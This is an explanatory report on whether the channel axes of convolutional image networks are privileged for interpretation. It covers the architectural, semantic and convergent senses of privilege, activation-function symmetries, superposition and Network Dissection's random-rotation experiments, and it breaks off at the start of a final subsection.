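# Do convolutional channels form a privileged basis for interpretation?

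## Channels, directions and what "privileged" can mean

People use convolutional neural networks mostly to process images. These networks pass an image through a series of layers, most of which work by convolution. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the layer's input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath them and adds up the products, so the sum is high where the input resembles the pattern in the weights. Applying one filter at every position produces one output map, called a channel, so a layer has as many channels as filters. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has 256 channels.

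Filters in the first layer take the red, green and blue values of the pixels as input. Filters in later layers combine all the channels of the layer below, so they can respond to more complicated patterns. After the filters compute their sums, the layer usually applies an activation function to each channel separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

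Training determines what a filter responds to by adjusting the weights to reduce the network's errors at some task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Researchers then examine the trained filters to find out what they respond to, and some filters seem to have a simple meaning. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on ways of visualising the image classifier GoogLeNet, shows detectors that seem to stand for "floppy ear", "dog snout" and "fur". The article uses GoogLeNet because its units "seem unusually semantically meaningful", so it is not a typical case. It pictures a layer's output as a cube of numbers, with two sides for position in the image and the third for the channel. Much work on interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, divides this cube by channel and looks for a name for each slice, although the cube can be divided in many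 other ways.

### Directions, bases and rotations

At each position in the image, a layer with 256 channels has 256 numbers, one from each channel. Together they form a vector, which is a point in a 256-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

A direction in that space is a weighted combination of channels. To read a vector $a$ along a direction $d$, multiply each channel's value by the weight that $d$ gives to that channel and add up the results:

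$$d \cdot a = d_1a_1 + d_2a_2 + \dots + d_na_n$$

By convention, the squares of the weights sum to one, so readings along different directions are comparable. A channel axis is a direction that puts all the weight on one channel. A basis is a set of as many directions as there are dimensions, whose readings together determine the whole vector. The channel axes are one basis, and rotating them gives another set of perpendicular axes. Rotation preserves every distance and angle between points, but each new axis generally mixes many channels.

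For example, suppose one channel responds to wheels and another to fur, and a clear example of either scores 10 on its channel. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the wheel and fur readings $w$ and $f$ become $p = (w+f)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (f-w)/\sqrt{2}$ on the new axes.

| Patch of the image | Wheel channel | Fur channel | New axis p | New axis q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tyre | 10 | 0 | 7.07 | −7.07 |
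| A dog's back | 0 | 10 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| A dog lying against a tyre | 10 | 10 | 14.14 | 0 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Axis p responds equally to tyres and dogs, so anyone who inspected it alone would struggle to name it. Axis q is positive for fur and negative for wheels, and it has the same reading for a dog against a tyre as for an empty road. The rotation loses no information, however, because the old readings can be recovered exactly as $w = (p-q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $f = (p+q)/\sqrt{2}$. The tyre and the dog's back are 14.14 units apart on either pair of axes. If the next layer's weights included the reverse rotation, it would compute the same output as before.

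Every rotation of a layer's channels holds the same amount of information, so if the channel axes are special, something other than information content must make them so.

### Three senses of "privileged"

A basis is privileged if it differs from a random rotation of itself in some specified way. The literature uses at least three such criteria, and authors do not always say which one they mean.

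*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks, uses "privileged" in the architectural sense. A basis is privileged when something in the architecture makes its directions special. Word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents words, have no such basis. Multiplying all the embeddings by a random invertible matrix, and the weights that read them by its inverse, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A convolutional layer with a ReLU does not allow arbitrary changes of basis, because the ReLU acts on each channel separately. In the example, it leaves the tyre's wheel and fur readings of 10 and 0 as they are. On the rotated axes, it would turn the tyre's −7.07 into zero, and rotating back would then give 5 for wheel and 5 for fur. This kind of privilege can be established from the design alone, without looking at any images.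 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still uses the same definition.

A basis is privileged in the semantic sense if its axes match concepts that people have names for better than random directions do. Finding a channel that detects dogs does not show that the channel axes are special, because a random mixture of channels might also detect something nameable. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which introduces a method of scoring channels against labelled images, sets out two rival hypotheses. The first is that interpretability belongs to the representation as a whole, so almost any direction would reveal a concept. The second is that interpretable directions are unusual, and training converges on a special basis that aligns them with individual units. The paper describes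 the first as the default assumption of the time, supported by earlier work that had found no difference between single units and random combinations of them.

According to Elhage and colleagues, an activation function may encourage a network to represent properties along the channel axes, but does not guarantee that it will. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* likewise says that even where the architecture distinguishes these axes, a network can represent properties as combinations of them.

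The convergent sense concerns whether two networks with the same design but different random starting weights learn the same channels. The numbering of channels is arbitrary, so channel 17 in one network might correspond to channel 203 in the other, and a fair comparison has to find the best pairing first. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) distinguishes a "convergent basis hypothesis", on which separately trained networks reach similar individual units, from an "arbitrary basis hypothesis", on which they reach similar spaces with arbitrarily rotated axes. If one network had the wheel and fur channels and another had p and q, the pair would fit the arbitrary hypothesis, because all the distances between images would agree but no channel in one network would have a counterpart in the other.

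Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, describe the same contrast as weak versus strong alignment. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual axes match one to one, apart from changes of scale. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report axes that are consistent between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and also between networks and brains.

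Unlike the semantic sense, convergence needs no human labels. Two networks could both have a channel for a texture that has no name in any language. This possibility matters in practice, since Khosla and Williams remark that most hidden units have no discernible meaning, although the network's performance still depends on them.

An architecture can also privilege a basis without making equally good networks converge on the same one. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, randomly rotated the values going into the activation functions of a trained convolutional network, then retrained the later layers. Retraining could not recover the lost accuracy, so the choice of axes mattered to that network. But when they compared networks trained from different starting points, they found no unique basis that all of them reached.

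Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) use "privileged" more loosely in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They write that a convolutional network may use "a non-privileged basis to encode concepts", by which they appear to mean that the concepts lie off the channel axes. Elhage and colleagues treat the units of a convolutional network as a standard example of a privileged basis, wherever the concepts lie. The two statements are compatible because the first is about where concepts lie and the second is about where the activation function acts.

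### Why privilege does not imply completeness

Suppose someone writes down one meaning for each channel in a layer. The list is complete if it accounts for everything the layer represents. It may be incomplete even though the channel values themselves, like the values on any rotated axes, always contain all of that information.

In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. A concept is a property that people have named and labelled in a dataset. Barez and colleagues use these words differently. They allow a concept to have no human name, and use "feature" only for the structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept.

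Even if the wheel and fur channels are privileged in all three senses, labelling them can miss a concept that the layer represents. In this example, a ReLU acts on each channel separately, the channels match their concepts better than the rotated axes do, and other networks trained on the same images also end up with a wheel channel and a fur channel. Patches of mud produce a reading of 6 on both channels, and a filter in the next layer adds the two readings, subtracts 10 and applies a ReLU. The filter outputs 2 for mud and zero for a tyre or a dog's back on its own. The layer therefore represents mud in a form that the rest of the network can use, but the list "wheel, fur" leaves it out. A person relying on the list would describe a muddy patch as somewhat wheel-like and somewhat furry.

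All three kinds of privilege remain. The wheel channel still scores 10 for tyres and 6 for mud, so a threshold between those values picks out wheels perfectly. Switching to the rotated axes would not help, because there are three features and only two perpendicular axes. Axis p lies along the mud direction and gives 8.49 for mud, but it also gives 7.07 for a tyre and 14.14 for a dog lying against a tyre.

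In this arrangement, called superposition, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to one another. As a result, the features interfere. The dog against the tyre gives the mud filter a reading of 10, five times what real mud produces. If dogs seldom lie against tyres, this error does little harm, and the network can represent a feature for which it had no spare channel. Elhage and colleagues treat rarity as the central condition, because the less often features are active together, the less harm their interference does.

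A list can also fall short because of its vocabulary. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, and according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* they appear to differ in how droopy the ear is, how long it is and what surrounds it. Labelling them all "floppy ear" loses those differences. Other patterns are familiar to the eye but have no convenient name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water. Any score based on a fixed vocabulary has the same limit. Zhou and colleagues use 1,197 labelled concepts, and point out that a unit matching a concept outside that set will not score well, even if its meaning would be clear to a person. They also expected some concepts to align with combinations of units, but measured single units because they were asking how well individual units match concepts. A higher score for channels than for random directions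 is therefore evidence of semantic privilege, but not a measure of what share of the layer's features the channels cover.

Individual channels can resist a one-word label in different ways, and the terms for these are easy to confuse:

- A polysemantic channel responds strongly to several unrelated features.
- A multifaceted channel responds to several different-looking forms of one concept, as a "car" channel might to both a bonnet and a dashboard.
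- A multimodal channel responds to one concept across photographs, drawings and written words.

Labelling each channel with one meaning fails only for polysemantic channels. A multifaceted or multimodal channel has a single meaning, although the images that activate it most strongly may look so different that an observer mistakes it for polysemantic. Hesse and colleagues give a clear example of a polysemantic channel from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, where channel 1660 in the penultimate layer activates strongly for both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic only if it responds strongly to both concepts and changing its activation alters the network's behaviour with respect to both.

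Polysemantic channels can arise without superposition. Suppose a layer has two channels, p and q, and represents only wheels and fur, along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the channel axes. Channel p would respond to both features, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. If the layer also represented mud, no rotation could do this for all three features. We therefore can't tell from a polysemantic channel alone whether a better basis exists or whether the layer has too many features for any basis to separate.

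## Why the activation function singles out the channel axes

If a layer's channel values pass straight into another set of filters, nothing in the arithmetic favours the channel axes. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$ and the next multiplies the result by $V$. Choose any rotation $Q$, replace $W$ with $QW$, and replace $V$ with $VQ^{-1}$, where $Q^{-1}$ is the reverse rotation. The two changes cancel:

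$$(VQ^{-1})(QW) = VW$$

The values between the layers are now different, but the output is the same for every image. In a convolutional network, $Q$ mixes the channels in the same way at every position and does not mix values from different positions, so the cancellation still works.

A network made only of such steps would have no preferred axes in its middle layers. It would also be of little use, because a chain of linear maps equals a single linear map. Practical networks therefore put an activation function between the maps, which removes most of the freedom to rotate the axes.

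### What passes through a ReLU

Take a layer with two channels whose values before the ReLU are $x = (1, -1)$, and rotate by 45 degrees:

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The result depends on the order of the two operations.

| Order | After the first operation | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then rotation | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Rotation, then ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

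The next layer can't correct this mismatch with different weights, because the rotation, though it loses no information itself, changes what the ReLU discards. Let $x' = (0, -2)$ be a second input. Without the rotation, the ReLU turns $x$ into (1, 0) and $x'$ into (0, 0), so later layers can tell them apart. With the rotation first, $x'$ becomes (1.41, −1.41), and the ReLU then turns both inputs into (1.41, 0), so no later layer can tell them apart.

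Some other changes do pass through. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which ones for several activation functions. In their definition, an invertible matrix $A$ passes through an activation function $\sigma$ if some other invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

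The next layer can then undo $B$, so the network's output stays the same. For the ReLU, the matrices that qualify are those that reorder the channels, multiply each one by a positive number, or do both. For example, swapping two channels and doubling one turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_2, 2x_1)$. Since $\text{ReLU}(2x_1) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1)$, the swap and the doubling give the same result before or after the ReLU. A negative multiplier fails because $\text{ReLU}(-x_1)$ is nonzero only when $x_1$ is negative, and $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ is zero for all those values.

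Mixing two channels fails for a different reason. Suppose a new channel is $x_1 + x_2$. After a ReLU, a small change in $x_1$ affects the output only if the sum is positive, which also depends on $x_2$. If the ReLU acts on $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, the effect of a small change in $x_1$ on any weighted sum of the results depends on $x_1$ alone, so no choice of $B$ can make the two outputs match for all inputs. The only rotations that pass through a ReLU are therefore those that reorder the channels.

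The proof hardly uses the ReLU's particular shape, and other activation functions give similar results.

| Activation function | Changes that pass through |
|---|---|
| None | Every invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Sigmoid, which squeezes values into the range from 0 to 1 | Reordering only |
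| GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU | Reordering only |

Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse for the ReLU. If every permitted change maps some finite set of half-lines onto itself, all of those half-lines must lie along channel axes. The permitted changes therefore identify the axes. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the underlying lemma as classical and credits it partly to Sussmann (1992) and Chen and colleagues (1993). The lemma covers any activation function that acts on one coordinate at a time and is not simply a linear map plus a constant.

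To test the theory on a trained network, Godfrey and colleagues used a five-layer convolutional network that classified small photographs with about 87 per cent accuracy. They transformed the values entering one ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Randomly reordering and rescaling the channels reduced accuracy far less than randomly rotating them. This result agrees with the retraining experiment by Brown and colleagues.

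### The parts of a convolutional network

The argument applies most directly to the values just before a ReLU, because those are the coordinates it acts on. But if the next operation after the ReLU is a set of filters, they can absorb a rotation of the ReLU's output, for the same reason that $V$ could absorb one above. Zhou and colleagues relied on this when they compared AlexNet with a rotated version that computes the same function.

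The shape of the data after the ReLU can still show where the channel axes are, even though the next layer could work equally well with other axes. No channel value is negative after the ReLU, so every point lies in the region between the positive halves of the channel axes. In the earlier example of wheels and fur, a tyre had a reading of −7.07 on the rotated axis q, which would be impossible on a channel axis after a ReLU.

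Many networks follow the ReLU with max pooling, which shrinks each channel by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Godfrey and colleagues' theory does not cover this operation, but a small example shows that, as with the ReLU, rotating the channels before it can give a different result from rotating them after it. Suppose two neighbouring positions hold the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Max pooling combines them into (1, 1), which the 45-degree rotation turns into (0, 1.41). If the rotation comes first, the vectors become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and max pooling gives (0.71, 0.71). Average pooling gives the same result in either order, because it is linear and treats every channel alike.

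Batch normalisation also works channel by channel. During training, it subtracts a channel's mean over a batch of images, divides by the channel's spread, multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. Godfrey and colleagues point out that this cancels any earlier positive rescaling of the channel. It does not cancel a rotation. If two uncorrelated channels have spreads of 1 and 3, batch normalisation brings both to 1, so the cloud of points becomes as wide as it is long. If the channels are first rotated by 45 degrees, both axes have a spread of 2.24, and dividing by it shrinks the cloud but leaves it three times as long as it is wide.

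The gains also single out the channel axes, because each channel has its own gain. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* makes this point about layer normalisation, a related operation, and notes that the effect does not depend on the activation function.

The case is weaker for residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Applying the same rotation to two vectors and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then rotating the sum, so addition favours no particular axes. However, both vectors must use the same axes. Godfrey and colleagues show that reordering the channels at one residual connection leaves the network's function unchanged if the channels at all the connected layers are reordered in the same way.

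So whether a residual sum has special axes depends on what the network does with it next. ResNet-50 applies a ReLU to the sum, so the original argument holds. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, passes the sum on without an activation function. Leaving normalisation aside, one could apply the same rotation to all the filters that add to the sum or read from it without changing the network's output. Yamins and Nayebi similarly find that in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the hidden units inside each block have preferred axes but the running sum that connects the blocks does not.

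### Interpretability with and without a ReLU

This difference between architectures allows a test of whether the ReLU helps make the channel axes meaningful. Godfrey and colleagues compared three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 without the ReLU after each residual sum, and a ConvNeXt of comparable size. The modified ResNet still classified 76.1 per cent of images correctly. In each network, they gradually rotated the residual output from the channel axes to a random basis and used Zhou and colleagues' Network Dissection to count the axes that matched a labelled concept.

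In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of interpretable axes fell as the rotation grew. In the modified ResNet-50 it stayed about the same, and in the ConvNeXt it rose. It also rose at a convolutional layer inside a residual block of the modified ResNet-50. If channels were interpretable simply because they are channels, rotation should have reduced the share in every case.

The comparison between the two ResNets is more informative, since a ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in many ways besides the missing ReLU. The flat curve fits the theory, but even in that comparison a low starting point might account for part of it. The two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer concept detectors in any basis, so rotating the axes could remove fewer of them. In their abstract, Godfrey and colleagues offer the symmetry argument only as a speculative justification for studying single units, and only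 for layers with suitable activation functions.

### Moving the activation function's axes

Removing a ReLU takes the special axes away. A more direct test of cause and effect is to move them and see whether the representation follows. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, did this with the activation function tanh, which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1. Networks normally apply tanh to each coordinate separately. Bird's networks take readings along a different set of directions $b_i$, apply tanh to those readings and put the vector back together:

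$$\sigma(x) = \sum_i \tanh(x \cdot b_i)\, b_i$$

If the $b_i$ are the usual coordinate axes, this is ordinary tanh. If they are rotated, the activation function privileges the rotated axes instead of the usual ones.

Bird trained small autoencoders on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it. The rest of the design avoided favouring any axes. The networks used no normalisation, and they trained with a simple form of gradient descent because most adaptive methods adjust each coordinate separately. They had no class labels to predict, since a classifier's final layer normally gives each class its own axis. In the main experiment, no activation function came before the compressed vector, so any clustering in it had to come from the learned weights.

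The method rotates a unit vector through the plane containing two of the privileged directions and measures, at each angle, the share of activation vectors that lie within a fixed cone around it. In the main experiment, the cone extended about 26 degrees from its centre. If the activations cluster around the privileged directions, the share peaks each time the rotating vector passes one. If they cluster halfway between those directions, the peaks appear there instead. If they don't cluster, the share stays roughly level.

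The counts were low and showed no pattern before training, but afterward they rose and fell in step with the privileged directions. Bird repeated the measurement along the usual coordinate axes and along random ones, and found no comparable signal. The representation had aligned with the activation function's new axes, so the usual axes are special only because networks normally apply their activation functions along them.

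However, the clustering was uneven. In some planes the spotlight contained around 90 per cent of the data at its peaks, but in many others it contained almost none, which suggests that the activations used only some of the directions. With some less common sets of directions, the small networks' activations gathered between the privileged directions, not along them. An activation function can therefore organise a representation around its axes even when the data do not lie on them.

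These experiments left open whether the clustering itself depends on having special axes, because every version of the activation function had some. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, addressed this with a version of tanh that has none. It squeezes the length of the whole vector and leaves its direction unchanged:

$$\sigma(x) = \tanh(\lVert x \rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

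With a rotation-symmetric version of tanh, rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. This version matches ordinary tanh along the coordinate axes and differs from it only off those axes. In autoencoders with ordinary tanh, activations tended to form separate clusters, while in those with the rotation-symmetric version they stayed spread out continuously. A family of functions based on the leaky ReLU showed the same contrast. In preliminary results, stronger clustering went with larger reconstruction errors, so clustering may make reconstruction worse.

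Together, the two studies give good evidence that activation functions shape representations, but only in small, fully connected networks. Bird did not test convolutional networks. The experiments also deliberately left out adaptive training, normalisation and class labels, which a trained image classifier combines. Each of these could strengthen the tendency of representations to align with the channel axes or interfere with it.

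### Hard tasks and matching units

Bird's experiments concern one network at a time. Yamins and Nayebi apply the same arithmetic to two networks that solve the same task and prove that, under certain conditions, similar representations must also have matching axes. They call their theory contravariance because the range of possible solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

Their first theorem assumes that two networks' pre-activation values are weakly aligned at two successive layers. It applies to the axes that a network uses. With a ReLU, a unit's axis counts as used if the unit's pre-activation value crosses zero somewhere in the task's data and the next layer gives the unit nonzero weight. If the value is always positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the unit behaves like part of a linear map and the ReLU does not single out its axis.

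The proof compares where kinks occur in the two networks. A ReLU's output is flat below zero and sloped above it, so each unit that the next layer uses puts a kink in that layer's values at the inputs where the unit crosses zero. The linear maps that align the two networks can stretch, turn and shift a kink, but they can't remove or create one. Every kink in the first network must therefore have a counterpart in the second at the same inputs. Two units that cross zero at the same inputs must be rescaled copies of each other, so the axes match one to one.

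The number of axes that must match depends on the task. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by $m$, the smallest number of axes a network of the given design must use to reach a chosen level of performance. If the layer has $d$ units, at least a fraction $m/d$ of them must have a match. In a layer of 256 units, this guarantees a match for at least 75 per cent of the units if $m$ is 192, but only about 10 per cent if $m$ is 26. Another version of the theorem allows for imperfect alignment and lowers the guarantee as the errors grow.

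This theorem assumes that the networks are already similar at two successive layers. A further theorem, called zippering, assumes similarity only at the last layer compared. If the layers before it are minimal, roughly meaning that no unit duplicates what other units compute, then the units one layer earlier must also match. The same argument then applies to the layer before that, and so on back through the network. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

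Real networks only partly meet these assumptions, and nobody has measured how closely. On difficulty, Yamins and Nayebi expect $m/d$ to be moderate or high in many trained networks. They argue that ResNet layers are narrow compared with the variety of images in ImageNet, and that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. They present this as a reasonable starting assumption and propose checking it by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

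Minimality is harder to defend, because nothing in ordinary training prevents two channels from serving nearly the same function. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear detectors that are similar, although not exact copies. Training might also lead networks towards the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this, but list it as an open question.

In practice, the last layers of two networks never agree perfectly, and the guarantee weakens with each earlier layer. A constant at each layer limits how much the error can grow between that layer and the one before it. If that constant were 2, five layers could multiply the squared error by 1,024, and the guarantee might no longer rule anything out. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for standard architectures. They also state the main theorems for plain layers and treat convolutional networks as a likely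 extension. Khosla and Williams did measure above-chance agreement between convolutional networks. The theory explains why separately trained networks might share their axes, but it does not yet predict how much agreement to expect.

### From a special axis to a meaningful one

These arguments don't depend on what a channel responds to. Two networks could satisfy the matching theorem even if each had a channel that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, like the one Hesse and colleagues found in ResNet-50. The theorem would guarantee that the two channels correspond, but neither would be easier to name.

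The activation function favors features that lie on the channel axes. Suppose a wheel channel has a value of 10 for wheels and stray values of up to 1 for everything else. Subtracting 1 before the ReLU removes the stray values and leaves wheels at 9. If the network spread wheels and fur across both channels, as on the rotated axes p and q, a cut-off on either channel would affect both features. This is one form of the incentive Elhage and colleagues describe, but other pressures can outweigh it, such as the need to represent more features than there are channels.

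Bird looked for meaning along the privileged axes, with mixed results. One unit in an autoencoder for photographs was negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and deer. Bird reads it as a detector of woodland scenes without sky or water. Another seemed to respond to round eyes, and perhaps to car headlights. A unit in a digit autoencoder was hard to describe. Bird picked these examples by hand, calls the results preliminary, and reports that some units showed no clear preference between categories.

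An untrained network shows most clearly that channel axes can be privileged in the architectural sense before the channels represent anything. Its filters contain random weights, but the ReLU still acts on each channel separately, so it commutes with the same reorderings and rescalings as in a trained network and fails to commute with the same rotations.

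## Network Dissection: what random rotation does to interpretable channels

Training might give the channel axes meanings, or it might make every direction in the layer about equally meaningful. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues supported the second possibility in an influential early study, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared single units with random combinations of units and found no difference in how meaningful they looked. They suggested that the meaning in the higher layers belongs to the activation space as a whole.

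### What top-scoring images can show

Szegedy and colleagues found the test images that gave a unit its highest values and looked for something those images had in common. They then did the same for random directions, ranking the images by $d \cdot a$. In both AlexNet and a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction seemed to belong together as well as the top images for a unit did.

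This is weak evidence, because the top images would probably look alike for almost any direction in a trained network. An image scores high along $d$ if its activation vector is long and points roughly the same way as $d$. Such images tend to have similar vectors, and a trained network tends to give similar vectors to similar images. The top images are also a tiny part of the data. Even if the nine highest-scoring images out of 50,000 all show buses, the channel might respond almost as strongly to thousands of lorries and shop fronts. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis did not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

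The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in a control experiment on a text model. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences that scored highest along a coordinate or direction. They found patterns in 80 per cent of the sets for 25 of the model's coordinates, 82 per cent of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14 per cent of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. The annotators were therefore responding to something in the top-scoring sets, but it did not distinguish coordinates from random directions.

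### How Network Dissection scores a channel

A fairer comparison would also count places where the channel responds but the concept is absent, or the concept is present but the channel doesn't respond. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an automatic score that counts both kinds of mismatch. The longer paper by Zhou and colleagues, from the same group, adds further experiments.

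The method needs images in which people have marked where each concept appears. The group merged five existing collections into such a dataset, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels cover the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

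For each channel $k$, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's value at every position.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of those values exceed.
3. Enlarge the channel's map to the size of the labelled image, filling the gaps by interpolating between neighbouring values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels form a mask, $M_k$.
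5. Compare the mask with the labelled area $L_c$ for each concept $c$.

The comparison uses a ratio called intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both the mask and the labelled area, and the denominator counts those in at least one of them. A perfect match gives 1, and no overlap gives 0. Both sums run over the whole dataset except for images that have no labels of the concept's type, so an image without texture labels, for example, does not count against a texture detector.

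Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If a channel passes for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest IoU. The layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its channels detect, so five channels for dogs add only one. Duplicates can be common. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which still uses the 0.04 cut-off, reports 407 detectors for 269 different concepts in ResNet18. Those detectors are learned directions, not channels, but the method counts them the same way.

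### Rotating the last layer of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues used this score to test the two hypotheses about interpretable units. They began with conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene in the Places205 dataset. If almost any direction reveals a concept, 256 random axes should match about as many concepts as the 256 channels do, though perhaps not the same ones. If interpretable directions are unusual, the random axes should match fewer.

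To get random axes, Network Dissection drew a rotation $Q$ uniformly from SO(256), the set of all rotations of a 256-dimensional space. It filled a 256-by-256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then went through the columns in turn, removing any component along the earlier columns and scaling the remainder to length one. Because the normal distribution favours no direction, this procedure favours no rotation. The paper then applied $Q$ to the channel values and scored each of the 256 new maps as if it were a channel.

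The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original.

Network Dissection also tested partial rotations. Any rotation of a 256-dimensional space turns 128 perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. The fractional power $Q^\alpha$ turns each plane by a fraction $\alpha$ of its angle, so $\alpha = 0$ leaves the channels unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ gives the full rotation. The number of unique detectors declined as $\alpha$ increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on Places365, a related collection with 365 kinds of scene, and the other on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both networks. It fell further in the Places365 network, which they attributed to that network having more detectors before rotation.

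Zhou and colleagues also compared the best single channel for each concept with the best rotated axis. For most concepts, the channel had both the higher IoU and the more consistent top images. For heads, however, the rotated axis had very consistent top images even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. So Szegedy and colleagues could have been right about what they saw even if channels matched concepts better than random directions.

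Two further results suggest that the detectors come from training and reflect the task. In the Places205 network, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the data. A network trained to colour in grey photographs, and so never given colour as input, had almost no colour detectors.

### Why retraining had to succeed

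Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network could still learn from rotated values. They took an AlexNet with 50.3 per cent accuracy on Places365 and froze it up to pool5, the max-pooling step after conv5. They then gave the three layers above pool5 new starting weights and retrained them, once on the unchanged pool5 values and once on the same values after a random rotation.

| Network | Accuracy on Places365 |
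|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50.3% |
| Retrained on unrotated values | 51.9% |
| Retrained on rotated values | 51.7% |

This control was bound to succeed, because the first retrained layer starts with a linear map whose weights can undo the rotation. Training should also find the rotated weights as easily as the originals. If the two versions start with weights that differ only by this rotation, each step of ordinary gradient descent preserves that relationship, so the two networks continue to compute the same function. If the starting weights are normally distributed, the rotated set is exactly as likely as the unrotated one. The two runs are then the same experiment with different random draws, and the gap of 0.2 points may be due to chance.

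The control confirms that accuracy and interpretability are separate, since two networks can compute the same function while one has a fifth as many unique detectors as the other. It doesn't test whether the choice of axes matters to the network, because the rotation came after the ReLU and the pooling. When Godfrey and colleagues rotated the values before a ReLU, retraining did not make up the lost accuracy.

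### The drop with batch normalisation

Both papers report that batch normalisation reduced the number of detectors. The group trained several versions of AlexNet on Places205. Three that differed only in their random starting weights reached about 50.0 per cent accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors. A version with batch normalisation at every convolutional layer reached 50.5 per cent but had significantly fewer. Since the first three differed so little, the starting weights alone probably don't explain the drop.

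Network Dissection suggests, as an intuition, that batch normalisation "whitens" the values at each layer, which makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. The effect might then resemble that of a random rotation.

One weakness of the guess is that batch normalisation only adjusts each channel separately, so it gives the network no new freedom to mix channels. Full whitening also removes the correlations between channels, which gives the data the same spread in every direction. Batch normalisation may still affect how training proceeds, but neither paper tested this by tracking the axes during training.

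Comparisons with other networks don't settle the matter. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, which both use batch normalisation, had more unique detectors than AlexNet, GoogLeNet or VGG-16, but they are also much deeper, and ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues warn that the count may favour large networks, and they found that widening AlexNet's conv5 raised it. VGG-16 had the most unique detectors relative to its number of channels.

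### Random axes are easy to beat

The 80 per cent fall is good evidence that conv5 is privileged in the semantic sense, since its channels match named concepts better than random axes do. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the second hypothesis, that the channels are a meaningful decomposition the network has learned, because random axes are a poor baseline for a reason that has little to do with meaning.

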